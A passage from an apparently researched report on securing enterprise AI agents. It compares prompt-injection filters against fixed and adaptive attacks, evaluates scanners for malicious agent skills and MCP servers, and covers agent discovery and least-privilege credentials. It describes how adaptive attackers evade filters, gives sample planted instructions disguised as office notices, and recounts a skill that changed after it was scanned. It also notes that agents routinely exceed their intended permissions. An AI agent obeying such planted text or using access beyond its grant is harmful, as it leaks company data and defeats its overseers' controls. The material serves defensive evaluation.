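Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless text. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. It also contains most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. When attacks appeared inside a tool result, PIGuard caught those from its training data no more often than new ones. PIGuard had apparently learned what an attack looks like in a particular kind of document. This fits Shah's finding that Microsoft's and Google's filters missed nearly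 all attacks inside logs.

The Horizon-Labs classifier did best on agents' tool results, catching 82% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Its developers had not trained it on any of the three benchmarks, so its ability to detect attacks appears to be real, but it caught only 38% of those in BIPIA. Even at the AgentDojo detection rate, only about one alert in thirteen would be real if one text in 1,000 contained an attack.

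The other problem is that testing with a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure how well a filter handles an attacker who can adapt. In an adaptive test, the tester submits an attack, checks whether the filter flags it and whether the agent obeys, then revises the attack and tries again. Liu used only fixed attacks, and he expects recall to fall when an attacker targets a specific filter.

The most influential adaptive test came out in October 2025. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four types:

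- **Prompting.** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers, reminders or carefully chosen instructions to the text the model reads.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model itself so that it resists attacks.
- **Filters.** These were Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor.
- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a secret test that a manipulated model should fail.

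Some of the 12 protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but all four filters were tested against planted instructions in 80 AgentDojo cases. A language model wrote eight versions of an attack at a time, basing each new set on how the agent had responded, how suspicious the filter had rated each version and how close each had come to success. It had up to 800 attempts per case. The table shows the results for agents based on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

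| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Median attempts before success, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter. A test with that attack would therefore give every filter a perfect score, including one that did nothing. (The 81% for Protect AI doesn't mean that its filter made things worse, because the researchers left out some tasks for that filter.)

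PIGuard was the most robust filter, but at its default setting it blocked so much harmless text that the Gemini agent completed 39% of its normal tasks instead of 74%.

The successful attacks are hard to filter because they resemble everyday company messages. One got past Protect AI's detector by citing a new company policy that required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary file. Another got past Prompt Guard with a note that an event's guest list was provisional and that the full list was available by emailing a registration bot. A filter that blocked messages like these would also block a lot of legitimate text. Without access to the company's policies, it has little besides the wording to tell them apart.

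People did even better than the program. The researchers ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote planted text for 40 challenges and watched the agent respond. As a group, they beat all 40. On the 29 challenges that the program also attempted, the best individual succeeded on 75% and the program on 69%. The group had an advantage because hundreds of people could try each challenge independently, while the program made only one run at it.

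These tests measure the worst case. Few real attackers can see a filter's score after each attempt, and sending hundreds of failed attacks to one company might attract attention. But an attacker can practise in private, since anyone can download Prompt Guard and many commercial filters are open to any paying customer. Once a message gets past the attacker's own copy of the filter, it may need only one attempt on the real target.

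### What later tests found

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with seven defences, including Prompt Guard and PIGuard. They ran five fixed and six adaptive attacks against each defence in AgentDojo and recorded the highest success rate among the attacks of each type. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

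Part of the rise comes from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Even with no defence, the highest success rate on Qwen rose from 46% to 58%.

The results for the two filters are more informative because they can be compared with no defence on the same 40 cases. Fixed attacks never succeeded more than 6% of the time against PIGuard. Across the six adaptive attacks, the average success rate was 34% with PIGuard, 28% with Prompt Guard and 32% with no defence. A single case changes the success rate of an attack by 2.5 percentage points, so these differences are too small to mean much, but neither filter gave clear protection against them.

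He et al. think such filters check for the wrong thing. The filters check whether a text looks like an attack, which an attacker can change by rewording it. In one example, an order to forward an earnings report becomes a remark that the morning meeting had agreed on the need to forward it. He et al. would rather have the agent check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. A model they trained to do this let through 2.9% of the adaptive attacks on average. They designed this defence themselves, so it still needs independent testing.

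Researchers are also trying to build better filters by training them against adaptive attacks. Cao and colleagues tested their web filter against an attacker that kept a record of its past successes and failures, and retrained the filter on the attacks that got through. They report that the filter then resisted new adaptive attacks and raised few false alarms. A customer would still want to see it tested against an attacker its developers did not build.

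A larger test in April 2026 seems to offer a solution. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a database access code, into the developer's instructions to a chatbot. An AI attacker then tried to get the chatbot to reveal them, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and reworking the ones that came closest. Nine configurations, including one with no defence, faced more than 20,000 attacks in total.

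Most of the defences still looked strong after 25 rounds. The input filter, which combined a list of forbidden patterns with a language model as judge, failed first, in round 39. Among the defences that relied on the model to obey its instructions, the one that lasted longest repeated the security rules at the start and end of those instructions. It failed in round 277. The only measure that held was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply matching the developer's instructions. The two configurations with this check, one of which added all the other defences, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

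That result is much narrower than it sounds. The check worked because the developer knew exactly which strings to look for. It would miss a secret that the chatbot paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also counted a leak only if the reply contained an exact match, so a disguised secret could get past the check without being counted, and a score of zero was almost guaranteed. The chatbot had no tools, and the attacker typed to it directly instead of planting text for it to read. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

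Such a check is still worth having for an agent when a company can list what must not leak, such as passwords and access keys. It doesn't help much against the poisoned calendar invite, because a company cannot list every sentence in its contracts, and the agent may have good reason to send some of those sentences to a customer.

The models themselves have become harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that by fall 2026 fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models. Even attacks people wrote for a public red-teaming contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. In one of their 100 scenarios, an agent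 booking a tutoring session reads planted text and instead records someone's vital signs in a health app.

The teams of agents could still reliably trick models that had looked robust, and they succeeded more often when they ran on stronger models. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate filters, so their results don't show how much those filters would have helped. The planted goals were harmless by design, and a model might have resisted an obviously damaging one. But the results suggest that improvements in AI help attackers as well as defenders.

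Customers have trouble checking a vendor's claims about adaptive attacks because most researchers who build adaptive attackers keep the code private to prevent misuse. Siren, the only public attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its filter had passed an adaptive test even if the test was weak.

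### Whether a filter is still a useful layer

Vendors reply that filters make attacks harder and should be used alongside other protections. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters useful but limited and saying they can stop unsophisticated attacks.

There is good evidence that filters stop many attacks that were not adapted to evade them. In *ContextLure* (2026), which tests attacks that exploit an agent's earlier conversation, Lakera Guard cut the success rate of the strongest version from 44.6% to 16.5%, and another filter cut it to 6.2%. However, instructions warning the model about such attacks cut it to 19.4%, almost as much as Lakera Guard did.

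Bhagwatkar and colleagues offer a better test of the claim about attackers' effort, because they raised that effort in stages. At first their Sanitizer looked nearly perfect. With an agent based on GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of a fixed attack on AgentDojo from 58% to zero, and it stopped every attack in their version of τ-bench. They took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy, and they found other faults. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed its task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools on the agent. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%.

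Researchers attacked two filters in AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, moving to a harder method only when an easier one failed. One was PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete suspicious passages.

| Attack method | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known attacks from the benchmark | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Added by seven templates that disguise the instruction as routine data | 64.0% | 12.5% |
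| Added by a language model that knows the defence and revises its attacks | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

The vendors' claim that a filter makes attacks harder holds up for the Sanitizer. Known attacks failed completely, and more than half of the successes required an attacker who knew the defence and adapted to it. PromptArmor gave much less protection, since a few reusable templates defeated it most of the time. A product can therefore do well on the standard benchmark and still barely make attacks harder.

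Getting past a filter can also take little extra effort. The adaptive attacker that brought the Sanitizer's total to 30% needed no more than ten rounds of revision by a language model. In Nasr and colleagues' test with Gemini, the median number of attempts before a success rose from 13 without a filter to between 21 and 46 with one. These medians leave out attacks that never succeeded, so they understate the filters' effect. Even so, having to make a few dozen automated attempts would not deter a thief who wants a company's contracts, though it might deter someone who sends the same crude message to thousands of companies.

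How much a filter adds also depends on the other layers. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. Two text filters are unlikely to fail independently, because a message that reads like an ordinary office notice can fool both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

Deep and colleagues had more success combining defences. On its own, the input filter eventually failed, as did every defence that relied on the model to follow instructions. But when they combined them all, without the check on replies, 5,000 attacks extracted only fragments of the instructions and no complete secret.

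Limiting the agent's actions adds a more distinct layer of defense, because an attacker can't directly get around the limit by rewording the malicious instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a research system that restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That was a single handwritten attack, far weaker than the searches that defeated the filters, so Progent has not yet been tested as hard as they were.

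## Scanners for the tools and skills that agents install

No skill scanner tested so far has caught most malicious skills without also flagging many harmless ones, and different scanners rarely flag the same skills. Even a correct result can go out of date, because an author can change a tool after the scan.

### Where agents get their tools

Developers share skills and MCP servers through public registries, as they do ordinary software packages. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Anyone can publish a server, and it runs with the credentials, files and network access of the employee who installs it. The registry has few of the safeguards that older package registries added over a decade, such as digital signatures and automated malware checks.

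ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates that the registry grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Few people seem to review them, since 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Yet 85% of the skills with readable text mentioned at least one sensitive capability, most often running commands or using the network.

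Other marketplaces mostly point to skills stored elsewhere. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub, where many developers keep their code. ClawHub stores its own copies, but Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills kept in GitHub repositories (project folders), so whoever controls the repository also controls the skill.

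A malicious skill can use any access the agent has. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 2,857 skills on ClawHub, in which the security firm Koi Research found 341 malicious ones. Koi later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew. Some of the malicious skills tricked users into installing malware, while others stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

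Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, but many skills contain no program and rely on written instructions. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of ClawHub's skills and in fewer than one in six from the other sources. A skill might tell the agent to read a settings file and include its contents in a web request. The instruction does nothing until an agent carries it out with its own legitimate tools. It might be reasonable in a backup skill, so a scanner has to judge whether it fits the skill's stated purpose.

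### Three ways to scan

The simplest scanners match known patterns. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses, checks files with about 70 antivirus engines and services that track the reputation of web addresses. Other scanners search code and text for suspicious strings, such as a command that deletes files or a password left in the code. This is fast and cheap to run, but a match can't show what the string is for.

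Kraishan ran 31 patterns over the source code of 14,353 MCP servers and checked 294 of the resulting alerts by hand, of which 56% were correct. Alerts about servers that rely on outside packages without specifying an exact version were correct 93% of the time, because that problem is visible in a single line. Only 17% were correct for command injection, where an attacker's input ends up in a command that the server runs, because matching a pattern doesn't show whether the input gets that far. Kraishan found no hidden instructions in any server's tool descriptions, so obvious attacks of this kind are rare at most, but his patterns would have missed disguised ones.

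A more thorough method is to trace how data moves through a program's code, for example from the text of a tool call to a command or a web request. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines this tracing with tests on the running server. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless servers, but it missed types of flaws it was not built to trace. Tracing mainly finds careless programming that an outsider could exploit. It can't check a skill that consists only of written instructions, because there is no code to trace.

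The remaining method is to use a language model to assess the skill. SkillSpector, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a model to examine a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. A model can assess whether a skill requests more access than its purpose needs, which pattern matching can't do. However, a model may treat any powerful tool as dangerous. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to her own computer, although the registry's review cleared the skill. NVIDIA's staff and their co-authors describe such results as advice about what the user is accepting, not as accusations.

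A model also can't detect problems in material it isn't given. In the *VIPER-MCP* tests, Cisco's product raised false alarms because its model relied on the tools' descriptions rather than their code. Another Cisco scanner, which checks only the list of tools that a server presents, did about as well as random guessing in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). Its recall on tampered servers was 15.9%, and its false positive rate was 16.3%.

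### How often scanners disagree

Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills. One used a language model, one matched patterns in the code and text, and the third was VirusTotal. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702, or 38% of the total. The language model alone accounted for 15,874 of these disagreements.

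Koc and colleagues found a similar pattern in 67,453 skills on May 31, 2026. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 and VirusTotal flagged 5,225. They had 3,286 flagged skills in common, compared with about 2,545 expected if they had flagged skills independently. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners.

Running several scanners on the same skill often gives conflicting results. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

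Results from one scanner can also vary between studies. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had checked in Holzbauer and colleagues' data from early 2026, but about 8% in Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May. The registry grew a great deal in between, and the studies may have counted flags differently, so the drop doesn't show that the skills became safer. Still, a company that blocks every flagged skill could have seen the share it blocks change sharply within months.

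### Which scanner is right

When two scanners disagree about a skill, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one made a mistake. For example, SkillSpector may flag a skill with broad access to email while VirusTotal does not. Both results can be correct, because SkillSpector looks for risky access and VirusTotal looks for known malware. Two scanners can also agree because they made the same mistake. To measure accuracy, researchers need a reference standard, which is a separate decision about each skill that they treat as the correct answer.

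Koc and colleagues used the verdicts of ClawScan, ClawHub's automated review. For nearly all the skills, ClawScan relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which received the three scanners' results and information about the skill's origin. ClawScan cleared 61.9% of the skills and labeled 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
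|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Pattern matching | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

The table supports the idea that the scanners detect different dangers. VirusTotal found most of the skills with malicious files, while SkillSpector mainly flagged skills with broad or poorly explained access. But these figures are not true recall rates, because ClawScan's verdict partly depends on the scanners it is used to evaluate. ClawScan and SkillSpector also both use language models, which may make the same errors. The researchers work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were studying their own organisations' tools. They acknowledge the circularity and say that human reviewers should examine the disputed cases.

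Xiong and Zhang did use human reviewers, on a much smaller scale. They selected 180 of the 276 skills for which they still had the exact files that the scanners had checked. Two people with software security experience labelled each skill without access to the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 of the 180, meaning that a person should look into a specific concern, which is a lower bar than calling a skill malicious.

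The language model had the highest recall against those labels, at 61%, with a false positive rate of 19%. VirusTotal had a recall of 25% and a false positive rate of 15%, while pattern matching had 22% and 5%. Combining the scanners would still have missed some skills, because the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of those that all three passed. These rates apply to the 276 skills and might be quite different for the whole registry.

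### A test on known malicious skills

*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took its reference labels from existing collections of malicious and harmless skills. Some of the malicious skills came from real marketplaces, and researchers had made others for testing. Removing duplicates and skills with conflicting labels left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones.

The researchers tested three scanners and several simple classifiers. The best classifier relied only on which words and phrases are more common in malicious skills. The main test used 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from collections that were not used to train the classifier.

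| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Trained word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

SkillFortify was about twice as likely to flag a harmless skill as a malicious one. The word classifier caught nearly every malicious skill but also flagged most harmless ones. It did much better on new skills from the collections it was trained on, wrongly flagging only 9.4% of harmless ones. It apparently learned how skills in those collections were written, as well as what makes a skill malicious.

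None of these results would justify blocking skills automatically. If 0.3% of skills were malicious, the share ClawScan reported, fewer than one in a hundred alerts from either Cisco's scanner or the word classifier would be real. Cisco's scanner would raise far fewer alerts than the classifier but miss nearly all the attacks.

The test probably understates what the full products can do. Wang and colleagues ran the scanners with fixed settings and gave them only each skill's main instruction file, so the test didn't cover malicious scripts bundled with a skill. They ran Cisco's scanner locally and counted only its two most serious ratings as detections. They ran SkillFortify offline. They ran SkillSpector without the language model that normally judges a skill's meaning, so its 0% recall doesn't describe the product that ClawHub uses.

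Of the 545 harmless skills, 455 came from one collection, and all 272 of SkillFortify's false alarms were on skills from that collection. The other 90 came from a benchmark related to SkillFortify. A company's own skills could produce a very different false positive rate, so a buyer should try a scanner on tools that its employees already use.

### Tools that change after the scan

A scan checks a tool only as it is at the time of the scan. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR Security, a startup that sells protection against malicious add-ons, demonstrated this problem with a fake skill called "brand-landingpage". AIR presented the skill as a way to build web pages with a Google design tool, got it accepted into a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars so that it would look popular, and then advertised it on Instagram.

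The skill directed agents to follow installation instructions at a web address AIR controlled. At first, the address led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the main registries cleared the skill because they examined only the submitted files. AIR then replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script collected only the user's email address, but a real attacker's script could have stolen files.

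AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. No one has confirmed that number, and AIR used its account of the experiment to promote its own marketplace. But there is independent evidence of the weakness. Trail of Bits, another security firm, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and real attackers have submitted clean skills while hosting the malicious part elsewhere.

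MCP servers also change often. Kraishan compared successive registry entries for 8,900 servers with more than one version. About 41% had changed at least once while keeping the same name and other identifiers. Most of these servers had rewritten descriptions, and much of that was probably ordinary editing. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but began sending requests to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor an agent already using the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

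The registry doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so an author can change what a tool does, or the description that leads a model to choose it, without the change appearing there.

An attacker may also be able to take over a skill from its author. If a developer renames a GitHub account, someone else can sometimes register the old name and recreate the repository. Marketplaces that still point to the old address then deliver the new owner's version. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way, across seven repositories. Most had few users, but one had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the account names themselves to keep attackers from using them.

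The usual defence is pinning, which means the agent installs only the exact version a reviewer approved. Pinning wouldn't have stopped AIR's fake skill, because the skill's files stayed the same and only the outside page changed. Pinning can also fail if the agent requests the approved version but doesn't verify that it received it. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described this flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. An attacker who controlled a plug-in's repository could make the request return malicious code. AIR says marketplaces cannot fully fix this and users have to update their agents.

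### AIR's product

AIR launched publicly in September 2026 with $50 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Greenoaks. Its product checks skills, plug-ins and MCP servers for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and software supply chain risks, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026).

AIR differs from a one-time scan mainly because it keeps checking after installation. Salivio (2026), in *AIR launches AI firewall with USD $50 million backing*, reports that the product continuously looks for add-ons across a company's agents and evaluates them. If AIR finds a malicious or unapproved add-on, the customer's security team can see which agents depend on it and revoke it throughout the company. With the fake landing-page skill, repeated checks might have detected the new installation page, and the company could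 then have removed the skill from every agent at once.

This could limit how far an attack spreads, but some agents may already have run the attacker's script before the next check. An attacker could also serve a harmless page to AIR's scanner and a malicious one to everyone else. AIR also still has to determine whether a page or skill is malicious, which has been difficult for other scanners. None of the scanner comparisons above included AIR's product.

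AIR also offers a marketplace of add-ons that it has already vetted. This may be the more reliable part of the product if a company blocks everything else, because an approved list keeps out all unknown skills, including malicious ones that a scanner would fail to recognise. However, employees can't use a new tool until someone approves it, and a vetted tool can still change later.

### Skills that are harmful only together

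Two skills can each pass a scan and still create a risk when a company installs both. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) illustrates this with a rule that flags any skill that can both read files and send data to the internet. A skill that can only read files passes, and so does one that can only send data, but an agent with both can copy a private file to an outside address.

A scanner could apply the same rule to the full set of installed skills. That would catch this pair, but it would also flag many ordinary agents, because office work often involves reading documents and using the internet. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) proposes a narrower measure of risk, based on how likely an agent is to use its skills in a particular sequence and how likely that sequence is to cause harm. Two skills that an agent never combines would add little risk by this measure.

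Those probabilities depend on the user's task and on what the agent has already read, and a scanner has neither piece of information before installation. For instance, a skill that summarises contracts and a skill that posts project updates may work together safely for months, until the agent reads a planted instruction to post a contract. Scanning the whole set can show a company that this is possible, but not whether it will happen.

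### Whether the surrounding project helps

Scanners may raise fewer false alarms if they consider the project that a skill belongs to. A skill that handles passwords looks suspicious by itself but makes sense in a repository for a password manager. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this on a random sample of skills from GitHub that had been flagged by both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis. They were able to examine 2,887 skill-repository pairs.

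A language model compared each skill with the project's description and up to three code files. The researchers combined its assessment with factors such as the project's age, activity and popularity, and concluded that only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This suggests that most of the original alerts were false, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 skills were safe. Two reviewers checked 20 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be harmless. Even if one in ten were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain none about 15% of the time. The researchers also left out ClawHub, where Koi Research had found hundreds of malicious skills, because its skills don't come with a GitHub project to compare.

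The method could also miss an attack like AIR's. In the 15 remaining cases, the skill matched its project but the project itself looked suspicious. AIR instead added a bad skill to a popular, legitimate repository. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also write a convincing project around a malicious skill. They did not test the method on skills known to be malicious, so its recall is unknown.

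The check costs only about $24 for 3,000 skills, so a marketplace could use it to decide which alerts a person should review first, without automatically clearing the rest.

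## Finding a company's agents and limiting their access

A company can limit an agent's access only if it knows the agent exists. These products find the company's agents, list what each one can reach, and replace broad, lasting credentials with narrower ones. But an agent can still do harm with only the access its job requires.

### How a product finds agents nobody registered

Employees can now build agents inside a customer database or project tracker without asking the IT department. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from Nudge Security, which sells software for finding these agents. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median company had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, including Zapier, ChatGPT and Atlassian's Rovo. More than half of these companies had agents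 on at least two platforms, so no single platform's admin page would list all their agents.

Another vendor, Opsin, reports a far higher count. Its announcement, carried in Barchart's *Opsin Labs Report* (2026), gives an average of one agent per employee in the companies it studied. The two vendors have different customers, and Opsin included drafts as well as live agents, so a count of agents means little unless the vendor defines what it counted.

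Discovery products combine several sources, each with its own gaps.

| Source | Agents it can find | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software on company devices | Coding agents and other programs on a laptop, with the MCP servers in their settings | Agents that run inside an online service |
| Browser extension | Agents that employees set up or use in a managed browser | Agents set up on a personal device or by another program |
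| Identity provider, the system that handles employee logins | Agents with their own accounts | Agents that use an employee's existing access |
| Network and AI gateway logs | Agents whose traffic crosses the company's network | Agents that move data directly between cloud services |
| Connections to business platforms | Agents built on those platforms, and outside tools linked to them | Agents on platforms the product has no connection to |

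An agent that a sales manager builds in an online customer database falls into most of these gaps. It doesn't run on her laptop, it has no account of its own, and its data may never cross the company's network. Connecting the discovery product to the database is the best way to find it.

To find agents on a platform, an administrator gives the product permission to read the platform's settings, and the product can then download the list of OAuth grants. OAuth is the standard behind the "allow" button that lets one online service use another without the employee's password. Each grant identifies the outside tool, the employee who approved it and the access she gave. If employees can build agents on the platform itself, the product also collects the platform's list of those agents. It then has to merge the results, since one agent may appear in several sources.

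A grant shows that a connection exists, but not whether an agent uses it. Nudge found at least one connection to Anthropic in 74% of companies and to OpenAI in 67%, but some of these may belong to chatbots that only read files when an employee asks. The discovery product also needs broad read access, which makes it another valuable target for attackers.

### What the inventory should contain

After finding the agents, many products offer posture management, which means continually looking for risky access and settings. The product keeps a record of each agent. For the meeting assistant in the calendar-invite example, the record might look like this:

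| Item | Meeting assistant |
|---|---|
| Owner | A sales manager |
| Credential | Her own OAuth grant, with no expiry date |
| Tools | Read the calendar, read files, send email |
| Data | Every file she can open, including contracts |
| Text from outsiders | Calendar invites |
| Risky setting | Can email anyone without approval |

Together, these entries describe an agent that reads text from strangers and can open confidential files and send them out of the company, even though no single entry is alarming. A posture product can report that combination before anyone attacks, and the company can then remove the agent's access to the contracts folder or require approval for outside email.

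An agent's owner matters because, as Markovic notes, an agent may keep its access after its creator changes jobs, and an OAuth grant lasts until someone revokes it. Without an owner, no one can say whether the agent still needs that access.

Vendors report that excessive access is common. Opsin classed 60% of the agents it studied as having too many permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey that Zenity paid for, describes agents exceeding their intended permissions as routine. Both companies sell a remedy. What counts as "too many" permissions is also partly a matter of judgement. A product can flag any permission an agent hasn't used for 90 days, but a finance agent may need one of those permissions at the end of the year.

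Some companies check access before an agent goes live. In *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Michael Scott, security chief of the data company Immuta. Immuta's employees can build agents on a company-managed platform, but each agent must pass a review before they can publish it, and each new connection must pass one too. When Scott audits an agent, he first asks whether it has its own identity or uses a person's.

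### Giving an agent its own identity

Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026) explains what ordinary login management assumes. A person logs in, receives the permissions of her role and works within them, while an account for a program runs a predictable task. An agent chooses its own steps, so its access needs can change from one request to the next. If it borrows an employee's login, the logs also attribute its actions to her. (Okta sells login management and has an interest in this new market.)

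*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), by Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists existing standards that could solve parts of the problem. With some details filled in, a system built on those standards could work as follows.

1. The company registers the meeting assistant under its own name and records an owner. A standard called SPIFFE can give the running program a cryptographic identity, so that it can prove which program it is.
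2. The sales manager asks the assistant to prepare tomorrow's meetings. The identity system records that the assistant is acting, and that it is acting for her.
3. The system works out what access to grant. One sensible rule is to grant only what the manager may do, the company allows this agent to do and the task requires. In set notation, that is *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*. The assistant then can't open the payroll even if the manager can.
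4. The system issues a token, a digital pass that works for perhaps ten minutes and opens only tomorrow's calendar and the linked documents.
5. The calendar and file systems check the token at each request and log both names.
6. The token expires. If the company needs to stop the agent sooner, it revokes the agent's right to obtain new tokens. Another standard, SCIM, can remove the agent's accounts from many systems at once.

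Scott argues for the same separation in step 3. He thinks companies should trust an agent less than the person using it, because the agent may reach its goal in a way that nobody expected when granting it access.

Step 3 is also the hardest, because someone or something has to decide what the task requires. Booth and colleagues leave this question open for agents whose actions nobody can fully predict. If a model sets the limits from the manager's request alone, it never reads the planted text. But if it can widen the limits after reading the invite, an attacker could use the planted text to make it do so.

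Short-lived tokens address thefts like the one that hit Salesloft Drift's customers, where the attackers used stolen OAuth tokens. The security firm LevelBlue describes similar abuse of tokens and keys in 2026 incidents, including one at the market research platform Klue. A stolen token that lasts ten minutes is much less useful than one that works for years. But an attacker who takes over the system that renews the tokens can request new ones. Revocation may also be slow, because some systems check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

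Binding a token to its holder gives more protection. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) proposes tokens that work for only one resource and only for the program that received them. The program has to prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

### What the specialist products add

Login management software can already create an account for an agent and delete it later. The specialist products mainly add the ability to find unregistered agents, link each agent to a responsible person and grant access that lasts for one task.

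Oasis Security started with the accounts and keys that ordinary programs use. Its product for agents turns a user's request into a set of permissions for one session and withdraws them afterwards (steps 3 to 6). Astrix, which Cisco agreed to buy, finds the keys and OAuth grants that already connect agents to company systems, and can replace them with short-lived credentials. A login system usually misses many of those grants because employees create them directly between two online services.

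Cyata, which Check Point bought, finds agents, matches them to employees and can ask an agent to justify a sensitive action. The justification is useful for the record but is a weak safeguard, because an agent that has accepted a planted instruction can still give a reasonable explanation. It might say, for example, that the meeting's organiser asked for the contracts.

*Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (Orbach, 2026) reports that the startup Dante Security monitors what agents do inside a company and connects their activity to the responsible employees. Making that connection matters most when an agent and an employee share a login, because the ordinary log then contains only the employee's name. A product can use other evidence, such as the agent platform's record of when the agent ran, but it may still guess wrong if the employee was working at the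 same time.

These descriptions come from the vendors. Independent tests are harder to find for identity products than for filters and scanners, so a buyer would benefit from planting a few unregistered agents and checking which ones a product finds.

### When one agent starts another

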